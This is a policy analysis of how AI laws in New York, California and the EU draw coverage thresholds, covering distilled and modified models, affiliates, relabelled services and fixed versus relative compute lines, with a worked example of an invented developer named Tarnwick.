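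Governor Hochul signed the bill on condition that legislators amend it. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes her objection that it imposed broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity". The March 2026 amendments met her concerns by aligning the Act with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reports that AI companies had been asking for much the same thing. None of these reasons concerns distillation specifically, and legislators seem to have dropped the distillation clause because California's law had no equivalent, not because anyone had shown that it would fail.

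One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources complained that the change let China off the hook. Given the $100 million condition, New York probably gave up less than this complaint suggests. The bigger loss is that New York now has the same gap as California. A covered developer can leave a distilled model out of its reports if that model's own training took no more than 10^26 operations, even if most of the developer's customers use it.

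Under EU law, a company might have the same duties for a small model it distils from its own systemic-risk model as for the original. The European Commission's guidelines name distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins, and they treat a provider's later development of a model as part of the same model. The guidelines contain no explicit rule on this case, though, and a distilled model with a large pre-training run of its own could count as new.

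A drafter who wanted to restore New York's clause could apply it to reports alone and drop the $100 million condition:

*A developer shall report any model that it knowingly trained on the outputs of a frontier model, if the compute for it cost more than $5 million and it scores within 10% of that frontier model on tests the authority has named.*

The word "knowingly" matters because web text now contains a great deal of chatbot output, so almost every new model learns something from larger ones. However, developers would find out only after training whether the clause covered them, and the authority would have to keep the tests current. The clause could instead require each frontier developer to list the models it has distilled from its frontier models. That would take very little work but would miss models that other companies distil.

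### Modified models

A law that treated anyone who changed an open-weight model as a regulated developer would cover thousands of hobbyists and small firms. But if no change counted, a company could take a nearly finished model and add its most dangerous abilities without having to report anything.

The European Commission uses a ratio to help decide when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version. The change must significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the Commission's guide is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so a company that trains it further with more than about 1.3 × 10^25 operations becomes a provider. Because the original is above the systemic-risk threshold, the Commission presumes that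 the new version also has high-impact capabilities, and the company must notify the Commission.

The Commission chose a ratio because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute in a larger model. A fixed amount would have treated the same change differently depending on the size of the original. If the company doesn't know the original's compute and can't estimate it, the cutoff becomes a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a systemic-risk model. For Llama, this fallback is nearly four times as strict as the ratio, so a company has a good reason to find the true figure. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet the criterion.

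California and New York count further training toward a model's total compute, but they also set a condition on the company doing that training. Under the definitions reproduced by the California Department of Technology, a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the 10^26 threshold. The amended New York text has the same condition. The table compares the two approaches.

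| Training of the original model | Training by a second company | Is the second company a provider in the EU? | Is it a frontier developer in California and New York? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^25 | No; the line is 1.3 × 10^25 | No |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 9 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | No; the line is 3 × 10^25 | No |
| 5 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 | No; the line is 1.7 × 10^26 | Yes |

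The third row shows a gap in the state laws. The new version took 1.1 × 10^26 operations in total and is a frontier model, but neither company used enough compute to be a frontier developer, so nobody has to report it. The state rule is easy to apply, since a company always knows how much compute it used, and it spares small firms. But it is as strict as the EU's only when the original model took about 3 × 10^26 operations or more.

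The EU ratio has the opposite weakness, because it becomes looser as models grow. It also leaves a gap near the 10^25 threshold. Suppose training the original model took 8 × 10^24 operations and a second company adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total is above 10^25, but the addition is less than a third of the original, so apparently nobody has to notify the Commission. The ratio is only a guide, and the Commission could still find the change significant.

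A drafter could combine the two approaches by covering anyone whose modification uses more than a third of the original model's compute or more than 3.3 × 10^24 operations, whichever is lower, if the new version's total compute is above the threshold. At $2 per chip-hour, 3.3 × 10^24 operations cost about $4.7 million, so hobbyists would still be exempt. The rule would also need to count successive modifications together, or several companies could avoid it by each making a change just below the limit.

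Even this clause would miss a modification that removes a model's safeguards, which can take very little compute. The original RAISE Act required the first developer's safety protocol to describe how it would test whether someone could modify the model, or use it to create another frontier model, in a way that raised the risk of critical harm. The amended Act has no equivalent requirement. The first developer can reasonably test for small changes that need little compute and that anyone might make. The Commission concluded that the original provider could not reasonably foresee how very large changes would affect risk, which is a good reason to give the modifier the duties for those changes.

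### Divided companies and models that change hands

New York's revenue test counts affiliates together, so a group cannot escape it by putting its AI work into a subsidiary with few sales. The amending bill published by the New York State Senate also counts control through intermediaries, so adding a holding company makes no difference. The drawback is that a small AI firm can become subject to the heavier duties as soon as a large group buys it, though the group presumably has the resources to meet them.

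New York's affiliate clause applies only to revenue. Suppose one subsidiary pre-trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and a sister company adds 6 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning, so that only their combined total exceeds 10^26. The Act's definition of a "person" would probably still cover them together, because it includes a "group of persons acting in concert". That phrase is broad enough to include partners with no common owner, which makes it useful to an authority, but its application is hard to predict. For example, two independent laboratories that share a training run might count as one person or two. A drafter could avoid some of this uncertainty by stating that a developer's compute includes all training of the same model by its affiliates and contractors.

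Affiliate rules work only if the authority can find out who owns each company. In New York, a large developer's disclosure statement must list everyone who owns at least 5% of a privately held company or has done so in the past five years. For a publicly traded company, it must list only owners of at least 50%. A developer that fails to file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day. However, a company that wrongly believes it is below the $500 million threshold will not file, so the office that collects the statements gets ownership details mainly from companies that accept they are covered. The office must also publish a list of companies that have filed, which at least lets competitors and journalists notice who is missing.

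A model can also move from one company to another after training. The original RAISE Act transferred the duties to the buyer if the seller gave up all its intellectual property rights in the model. The amended Act dropped this clause. When ownership of a frontier model changes, the Act now requires a new disclosure statement only from large frontier developers. A company that has bought a finished model without training one does not fit that definition. A replacement clause could read: *Whoever acquires the right to deploy and modify a frontier model takes on its developer's duties.* It would need an exception for ordinary customers who are allowed to fine-tune a model they rent.

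Under this year's amendments to the EU AI Act, the AI Office supervises AI systems built on a model from the same provider or another company in the provider's group, according to the CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A company therefore can't shift supervision of its chat assistant to a national authority by putting the assistant and the model in separate subsidiaries.

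### Divided and relabelled services

The anti-avoidance rule in Article 13 of the Digital Markets Act forbids companies from splitting their services, whether by contract, by technical means or in any other way, to get around the law's size thresholds. The Commission can demand information from a company it suspects of this, and can still designate the company as a gatekeeper even if it has split a service. The article also forbids existing gatekeepers from undermining their duties, for example through interface design.

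The words "in order to" make the ban depend on the developer's purpose. Suppose a developer offers a chat assistant under three names, each with 20 million users, and the law's threshold is 45 million. If internal emails show that it created the names to stay below the threshold, the ban clearly applies. If it acquired the three services from different companies and never merged them, it has an innocent explanation, even though each service still falls below the threshold.

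A clause based on facts avoids this problem: *Services that a developer and its affiliates offer for the same purpose count as one service, whatever their names.* The authority wouldn't have to prove a motive, and the three assistants would count as one service with up to 60 million users. However, a company with good commercial reasons for separate services would also have to count them as one. Companies could still dispute a service's purpose, as Apple did over its app stores. A drafter can use both clauses, with the factual one for ordinary cases and the ban on deliberate avoidance for unforeseen arrangements.

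The European Commission defines a model broadly, treating later work by the provider or its contractors as part of the same model. A new name or version number therefore doesn't restart the count of training compute. The disadvantage is that one legal "model" can include versions with quite different abilities, and the provider has to keep its documentation and risk assessment current for all of them.

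The guidelines also cover models that reach the EU indirectly. Suppose a developer outside the EU supplies a model to a software company, also outside the EU, which builds it into an accounting program and sells the program in France. The Commission treats the developer as the model's provider. If the developer has clearly ruled out use in the EU, the software company becomes the provider instead, so one of them always has the duties. The duties can also apply to a model that a company never sells, if the company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a service for others or that affect people's rights in the EU.

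### Designation as a backstop

A small reasoning model trained from scratch would fall outside every clause so far, because its developer has not derived it from another model, divided anything or changed a label. Regulators can cover it only if they have the power to designate individual models. The EU Commission has this power, but California's and New York's laws provide nothing similar.

The drawback is that a company can't be sure in advance which duties it will have. A start-up whose model took 6 × 10^24 operations may find out after release that it has to assess systemic risks and protect the model against theft, neither of which it has budgeted for. The EU reduces this harm by making the duties start only when the provider learns of the decision. But if a provider should have notified the Commission of its model and didn't, its duties run from the moment the model first met the condition,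 and the Commission can fine it.

A drafter can make designation more predictable by listing the criteria in the law, requiring the authority to publish its reasons and giving the company some months to comply. Each of these delays the authority when a model is dangerous. The law could therefore require incident reports immediately and give companies longer to meet the expensive duties.

Designation also depends on the authority hearing about the model, and the developer has no duty to report it. The EU relies partly on alerts from its scientific panel, which held its second regular meeting on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the Commission has also opened a complaints tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies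 that build on a model to report suspected violations by its provider. No model designations have been reported yet, so there is no evidence of how well these sources work.

Exemptions also need to be reversible. When the Commission accepts a provider's argument that its model is not among the most advanced, the provider has to notify it again if the facts behind the decision change substantially. The Commission can then reverse its decision. Without this condition, a provider could win an exemption for a weak model and keep it after making the model much stronger. The Commission does not accept safeguards as grounds for an exemption, because the risk remains and the provider has to keep managing it.

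### Who can change the threshold

All these clauses refer to a threshold that larger training budgets and better algorithms will make outdated. A fixed number in a statute is the most predictable kind of threshold, because a company planning a training run two years ahead knows what the number will be unless lawmakers change the law.

Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the EU Commission adjust its thresholds and add benchmarks without a new law. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object, normally within three months. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note from February 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and gave low priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk.

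The power to update a threshold quickly does not guarantee that anyone will use it. Bertuzzi reported in April that the Commission was reviewing its threshold but had not committed to changing it. The Center for Data Innovation still gave the figure as 10^25 on 28 August. In September, Bertin Martens of the think tank Bruegel told Taiwan's Central News Agency that hundreds of models would exceed it in the coming years and that the EU needed to re-examine it. As of early December 2026, there are no reports that the Commission has changed it.

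California's system is slower by design. The Department of Technology's first annual report on SB 53's definitions is due by 1 January 2027. The department closed its call for public input on 1 June 2026 and reserved the right to publish the responses with the senders' names. In August, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's list of required reports, showed that none had been filed. As of early December, there is no public indication that the department has published its recommendations or the responses.

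Only the legislature can act on the recommendations. A bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, a year after the report. If better algorithms continue to halve the compute needed for a given ability every nine months, it will fall by a factor of about 2.5 in that year. The department must keep the definition focused on the frontier, which favours raising the compute threshold. A drafter who worries about dangerous models that need less compute should state that the review can also lower the threshold.

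New York's office will recommend updates in its yearly reports from 2028. It can also make rules directly, whereas California's department must rely on recommendations, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes. But New York's text authorizes rules to implement the Act and mentions additional reporting requirements, not changes to the 10^26 figure. The office can therefore probably require more of covered developers but not extend the Act to new ones.

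The reach of a dollar threshold changes with prices, though not always in a useful way. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the amendments removed the $100 million compute-cost condition for frontier models. If the rental price of an H100 fell from $2 an hour to below about $1.42, a run of 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million, and the original law would no longer have covered the model. As computing became cheaper, the condition would have exempted more models, whether or not they were dangerous.

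### Fixed and relative thresholds

A relative threshold moves with the largest training run. For example, the law could cover any new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest existing one. With Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be about 5 × 10^25. If another company then trained a model with 3 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would rise to 3 × 10^26.

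Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected how many models each kind of threshold would cover. They estimated that total computing power used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go into training released models, and divided that share among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The table gives their median projections, with 90% intervals in brackets.

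| Models covered | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25, total by the end of the year | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26, total by the end of the year | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest model, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The first two rows include every model released so far, but the last row includes only one year's releases, so comparing 165 with 15 in 2028 exaggerates the advantage of a relative line. The median total above 10^25 rises by 48 in 2028, so it is fairer to compare about 48 new models with 15. Even so, the number of new models above a fixed line more than doubles between 2025 and 2028, while the number above a relative line hardly changes. An authority with a fixed staff could therefore plan its work much more easily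 with the relative line.

The intervals deserve more attention than the medians. By the end of 2028, the EU's current line could cover anywhere from 103 models to three times as many. Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020–2023, and every actual count fell within their 90% intervals. The test is weak because they built the method with data from the same years. Their data include only notable models, so the medians are more likely to be too low than too high. They also leave out models that other companies have modified, but some of the models they count may never be available in the EU.

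Kumar and Manning add that the choice depends on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from being close to the frontier. For known dangers, a relative line has the same weakness as the EU's rising bar for high-impact capabilities. Suppose training a model with a certain dangerous ability takes 5 × 10^25 operations today, which is also the relative line based on Grok 4. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, the line will reach 1.25 × 10^27 in two years. If algorithms keep improving at the rate above, such a model will then take only about 8 × 10^24 operations, roughly 160 times less than the line. The model would also fall below a fixed line at 5 × 10^25, but only by a factor of six, so the fixed line would need a much smaller correction to cover it.

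A relative line also lets one company change everyone else's duties. A developer halfway through a training run could lose or keep its duties depending on what a competitor releases that month. Kumar and Manning's version limits this problem by fixing the line at the start of a period, such as three months, for all models trained during it. For a run that lasts longer, the law should use the line in force when training began.

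A law can use both a fixed line and a relative one. Cheap duties, such as registration and incident reports, could apply above a fixed line that the authority may lower, so that it still receives information about models behind the frontier. Expensive duties, such as yearly audits, could apply above a relative line, which would keep the number of audits roughly stable. To set the relative line, the authority would need to know the size of the largest training run. The EU receives compute estimates from providers above its threshold, but New York's law does not list training compute among the required contents of a transparency report, so the state's office would have to require the figure by rule or rely on outsiders' estimates.

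## A worked example of one company under four definitions

A drafter can compare these kinds of boundary by applying them all to the same company. Tarnwick is an invented AI developer. It earns $450 million a year, and a data-labelling company it owns earns another $100 million, all from outside customers. Tarnwick has five products:

- The large model is a general-purpose model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. Tarnwick keeps the weights private and sells the model as a chat assistant.
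- The small model is a general-purpose model distilled from the large one. Its own training took 4 × 10^24 operations, including those used to generate the training text. Tarnwick keeps these weights private too, and rents the model to software companies, which use it to write and check code.
- The open model is a general-purpose model that took 8 × 10^25 operations. Anyone can download its weights, and Tarnwick also runs a free chat page for it.
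- The hiring tool runs on the small model and ranks job applicants.
- The biology model took 2 × 10^24 operations to train on protein and DNA sequences. It predicts how a change to a protein alters the protein's behaviour, and it can do nothing else. Tarnwick rents it to laboratories.

Counting a boundary's errors requires assumptions about how risky each product is. This example assumes that an authority should hear about four of them. The large and small models are good at breaking into computer systems, the hiring tool could reject people unfairly, and the biology model could help someone make a virus more dangerous. The open model is low-risk because it is more than a year behind the best models and people who tried to misuse it got nothing dangerous out of it. Real models of these sizes could be more or less dangerous than assumed here.

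A product counts as covered if Tarnwick must tell an authority about it without being asked. Leaving out a risky product counts as a miss, and including the open model counts as needless coverage. A report on the small model's hacking skills does not count as a report on the hiring tool, because the authority would not learn from it that employers use the model to choose staff.

### SB 53's compute and revenue tests

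The large model is above California's threshold of 10^26 operations, so Tarnwick is a frontier developer. Tarnwick and its affiliate together have $550 million in revenue, above the $500 million threshold for the heavier duties. AGORA's copy of the law refers to the "annual gross revenues" of the developer and its affiliates collectively, but has no rule for sales between them. If $60 million of the affiliate's revenue came from Tarnwick, the group's combined accounts would show $490 million, and Tarnwick could argue for the lighter duties.

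The small model is outside the law only because of how Tarnwick made it. Under SB 53, a model's compute includes the original training and any material modifications the developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". If Tarnwick had removed some of the large model's parameters and retrained the rest, the total would have been 3.04 × 10^26 operations and the small model would have been a frontier model. Instead, Tarnwick trained a new network on the large model's answers, which does not modify the large model. An earlier version of the bill might have covered the small model anyway. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the exclusion of foundation models below the compute threshold among the changes made to address opponents' concerns.

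The open model is below the threshold, so the law correctly leaves it out. But the law misses the hiring tool, which contains no frontier model, and the biology model, which is too narrow to be a foundation model and was trained with only a fiftieth of the required compute. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with biological weapons, but only if the help comes from a frontier model.

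Tarnwick could have worked out all of this before training, from its planned compute and the previous year's revenue.

### The EU's general-purpose and systemic-risk tests

The EU presumes systemic risk when a model is trained with more than 10^25 operations. Tarnwick's large model used 30 times that amount and its open model used eight times, so the company has to notify the European Commission of both. An open licence does not exempt a systemic-risk model.

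Tarnwick could argue that the open model is not among the most advanced. The European Commission says in its guidelines that it will consider how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold, so Tarnwick would need strong test results to outweigh the excess. If the Commission accepted the argument, the extra duties would still apply, needlessly, until it informed Tarnwick of the decision.

The small model is harder to classify. It writes text, and training it took 40 times the 10^23 operations in the Commission's test for general-purpose models, so Tarnwick must keep documentation that the AI Office can request. Whether Tarnwick must also notify the Commission depends on whether the small model is legally part of the large one. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) interprets the guidelines to mean that a smaller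 variant is still a general-purpose model if it came from a larger one that was. By the same reasoning, the small model could share the large model's systemic-risk status.

But the guidelines also tell developers to leave the parent model's compute out of the total for a distilled model. This instruction would have little purpose if a distilled model always had the same status as its parent. If Tarnwick had started the small model from the large model's weights, it would have had to include the large model's compute. Tarnwick started with a new network instead, so the small model is more likely to be separate. The tables below therefore count the small model as missed but uncertain.

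Both tests miss the hiring tool because neither depends on what customers do with a model. The EU AI Act's separate rules for high-risk uses will cover hiring software from December 2027. The biology model is not general-purpose, since it produces neither language nor pictures and does only one kind of task. The Commission could use its designation power on the small model but not on the biology model, because Article 51 of the Act applies only to general-purpose models.

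### A capability test for closed models

Suppose a third law covers any closed model that reaches a fixed score on a secret government test of hacking skill. The law resembles the US federal framework of August 2026, except that it is compulsory.

Suppose the large model passes the hacking threshold easily and the small model just reaches it. The law covers both, although the small model took only a seventy-fifth as much compute. It leaves out the open model, which is the right result here, but it would do the same if that model were the best in the world at hacking. It also misses the biology model, which cannot hack, and the hiring tool, because the test measures nothing relevant to job applicants.

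Before training, Tarnwick could be fairly confident about the large model but could only guess about the small one. It could not check either against the threshold, because the score is secret.

### A list of two products

The fourth law lists two categories, "general-purpose chatbots" and "hiring software". It covers the hiring tool and the chat assistant that runs on the large model. It also needlessly covers the open model, because of the free chat page. If Tarnwick published only the weights, it could reasonably argue that a file of numbers is not a chatbot.

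The list omits the small model because Tarnwick sells it as a coding service. A customer could add a chat window in an afternoon, but the chatbot would then be the customer's. The biology model is not on the list either.

A real law would need a fuller definition of each entry, like California's definition of a companion chatbot. In September 2026 the state replaced its rules on protecting children from these chatbots with much more extensive ones, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026). The new law uses the existing definition, so lawmakers could rewrite the duties without debating again which products are companion chatbots.

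### The first results

The last column lists products whose status Tarnwick could not have known before training. Each of these products also appears in the column for its eventual result. A product that a law correctly leaves out does not appear in that law's row.

| Boundary | Covered | Missed | Needlessly covered | Uncertain before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Large model | Small model, hiring tool, biology model | None | None |
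| EU general-purpose and systemic-risk tests | Large model | Small model, hiring tool, biology model | Open model | Small model |
| Capability test for closed models | Large model, small model | Hiring tool, biology model | None | Large model, small model |
| List of products | Large model, hiring tool | Small model, biology model | Open model | None |

If missed and needlessly covered products both count as errors, the capability test makes two, SB 53 and the list make three each, and the EU tests make four. But the capability test also leaves Tarnwick with the most uncertainty.

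This ranking depends heavily on the assumed risks. If the open model were dangerous, the list would have the fewest errors, with two, the EU tests and the capability test would have three each, and SB 53 would have four. If the small model were harmless instead, SB 53 and the list would tie at two errors, and the other two would have three each. The count also treats a needless report about the open model as equal to a missed report about a model that could help someone alter a virus, which few authorities would accept.

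Every boundary misses the biology model, and that result does not depend on the assumptions about the other products.

### Three lawful changes

Suppose Tarnwick makes three changes. It sells its affiliate on 1 October 2027. It replaces the large model with a successor that was trained with the same amount of compute and has the same abilities, publishes the successor's weights, and uses it to run the chat assistant. It also adds job interview recording to the hiring tool and advertises the tool as note-taking software, although the tool still ranks applicants. None of these changes breaks any of the four laws.

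The second table shows the results once the sale has taken full effect.

| Boundary | Covered | Missed | Needlessly covered | Uncertain before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Successor, with lighter duties | Small model, hiring tool, biology model | None | None |
| EU general-purpose and systemic-risk tests | Successor | Small model, hiring tool, biology model | Open model | Small model |
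| Capability test for closed models | Small model | Successor, hiring tool, biology model | None | Small model |
| List of products | Successor | Small model, hiring tool, biology model | Open model | None |

The capability test and the list now produce one more error each. SB 53 produces the same number of errors as before but requires much less of Tarnwick. The EU tests, which produced the most errors in the first table, are also the most stable. Their results do not change because they depend on neither revenue nor product names, and open weights do not exempt a model above the systemic-risk threshold.

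### Publishing the weights

The capability boundary moves most. It no longer covers the product that could do the most damage, even though this successor is as good at hacking as the model it replaced. The exemption also removes Tarnwick's uncertainty, because a developer that plans to publish a model's weights knows before training that the law will not cover the model.

Publishing the successor exempts Tarnwick, but it also lets other companies offer the model to Tarnwick's customers, so few developers would publish their best model just to avoid a report. But a developer that wanted to publish for other reasons would also be exempt.

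The law could restore coverage by removing the word "closed" and adding a deadline: *A developer shall submit any model that reaches the threshold before it gives the weights to anyone outside the company.* The successor would be covered again. The older open model would still not be covered because it would fail the hacking test, so the change would add no needless report in this example. The deadline matters because the authority could not ask for a delay if it received the report after publication.

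### Relabelling the hiring tool

This change takes only the hiring tool out of the list's coverage, but it is the cheapest of the three. Tarnwick needs to add a recording feature and run some new advertisements, and it keeps its customers.

To restore coverage, the list could define its entry by function: *Hiring software is software that scores, ranks or evaluates job applicants, whatever its seller calls it.* The definition includes "evaluates" because Tarnwick could otherwise avoid it by replacing its ranking with a written note such as "strong candidate, invite to interview". An inspector could test the tool by giving it some applications. A program that only recorded and transcribed interviews would not be covered.

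The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, published in May 2026, draw a similar distinction. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), software that points a recruiter to relevant data could be exempt as preparatory work, but software that gives a specific recommendation or evaluation would not be. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, adds that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even when a person makes the final choice.

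Mayer Brown reports that, under the draft, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not rule out high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of its intended purpose. Tarnwick could not avoid high-risk classification by advertising "an assistant for every office task". A claim that the tool is only for taking notes would be harder to rebut from the advertisements alone, but the instructions, which also count as evidence of intended purpose, would presumably still explain how to rank applicants. The functional clause is simpler for an inspector to apply, because the inspector can run the software without reading any of its documents.

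### Selling the affiliate

The sale leaves Tarnwick with $450 million in revenue, which is below SB 53's threshold for the heavier duties. The law is unclear about when those duties end. It counts the revenue that a developer "together with its affiliates" had in the preceding calendar year, and "affiliates" could mean the affiliates it has now or the affiliates it had that year.

If only current affiliates count, Tarnwick has the lighter duties as soon as the sale closes. If former affiliates count too, the heavier duties continue through 2027 because the group had $550 million in revenue in 2026. They would also continue through 2028, 15 months past the sale, because Tarnwick's own 2027 revenue ($450 million) plus nine months of the affiliate's ($75 million) comes to $525 million.

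After that, Tarnwick has only the lighter duties. Its transparency reports must cover matters such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but not the results of risk assessments. The state would usually hear from Tarnwick only after a critical safety incident. One of the four kinds of incident in the law, unauthorized access to a model's weights that causes death or injury, can hardly occur with a successor whose weights anyone may download.

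A clause against sham transactions would not help, because Tarnwick really has sold the business. The sale may leave it better able to afford the heavier duties, since it now has the buyer's money, which accountants would not normally count as revenue. A drafter who wanted to keep Tarnwick in the upper tier could add a spending test like the one Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed: *A frontier developer is also large if it spent more than $100 million on training AI models in the preceding calendar year.* At $2 per chip-hour, training the successor costs about $420 million, so Tarnwick would have the heavier duties in the year after the training run. If it then went a year without a large run, it could lose those duties the next year, unless the test covered several years.

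An earlier version of SB 53 set the revenue threshold at $100 million, and the sale would have made no difference at that level. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports that the bill also once let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The legislature replaced that power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology.

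### Products missed from the start

None of these clauses would bring the small model or the biology model under SB 53, because the law did not cover them even before Tarnwick changed anything.

The distillation clause that New York dropped would have covered the small model. At $2 per chip-hour, the model's own training cost about $5.6 million, just above the clause's $5 million minimum. Tarnwick had also spent more than $100 million on frontier models, as the clause required. If the minimum were set in computing operations instead of dollars, this result would not change with chip prices.

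To cover the biology model, a drafter could add the Biden order's separate threshold for biological models, which is 10^23 operations. The biology model took 20 times that many. With both additions, SB 53 would miss only the hiring tool, which needs a rule based on what the software does to job applicants.
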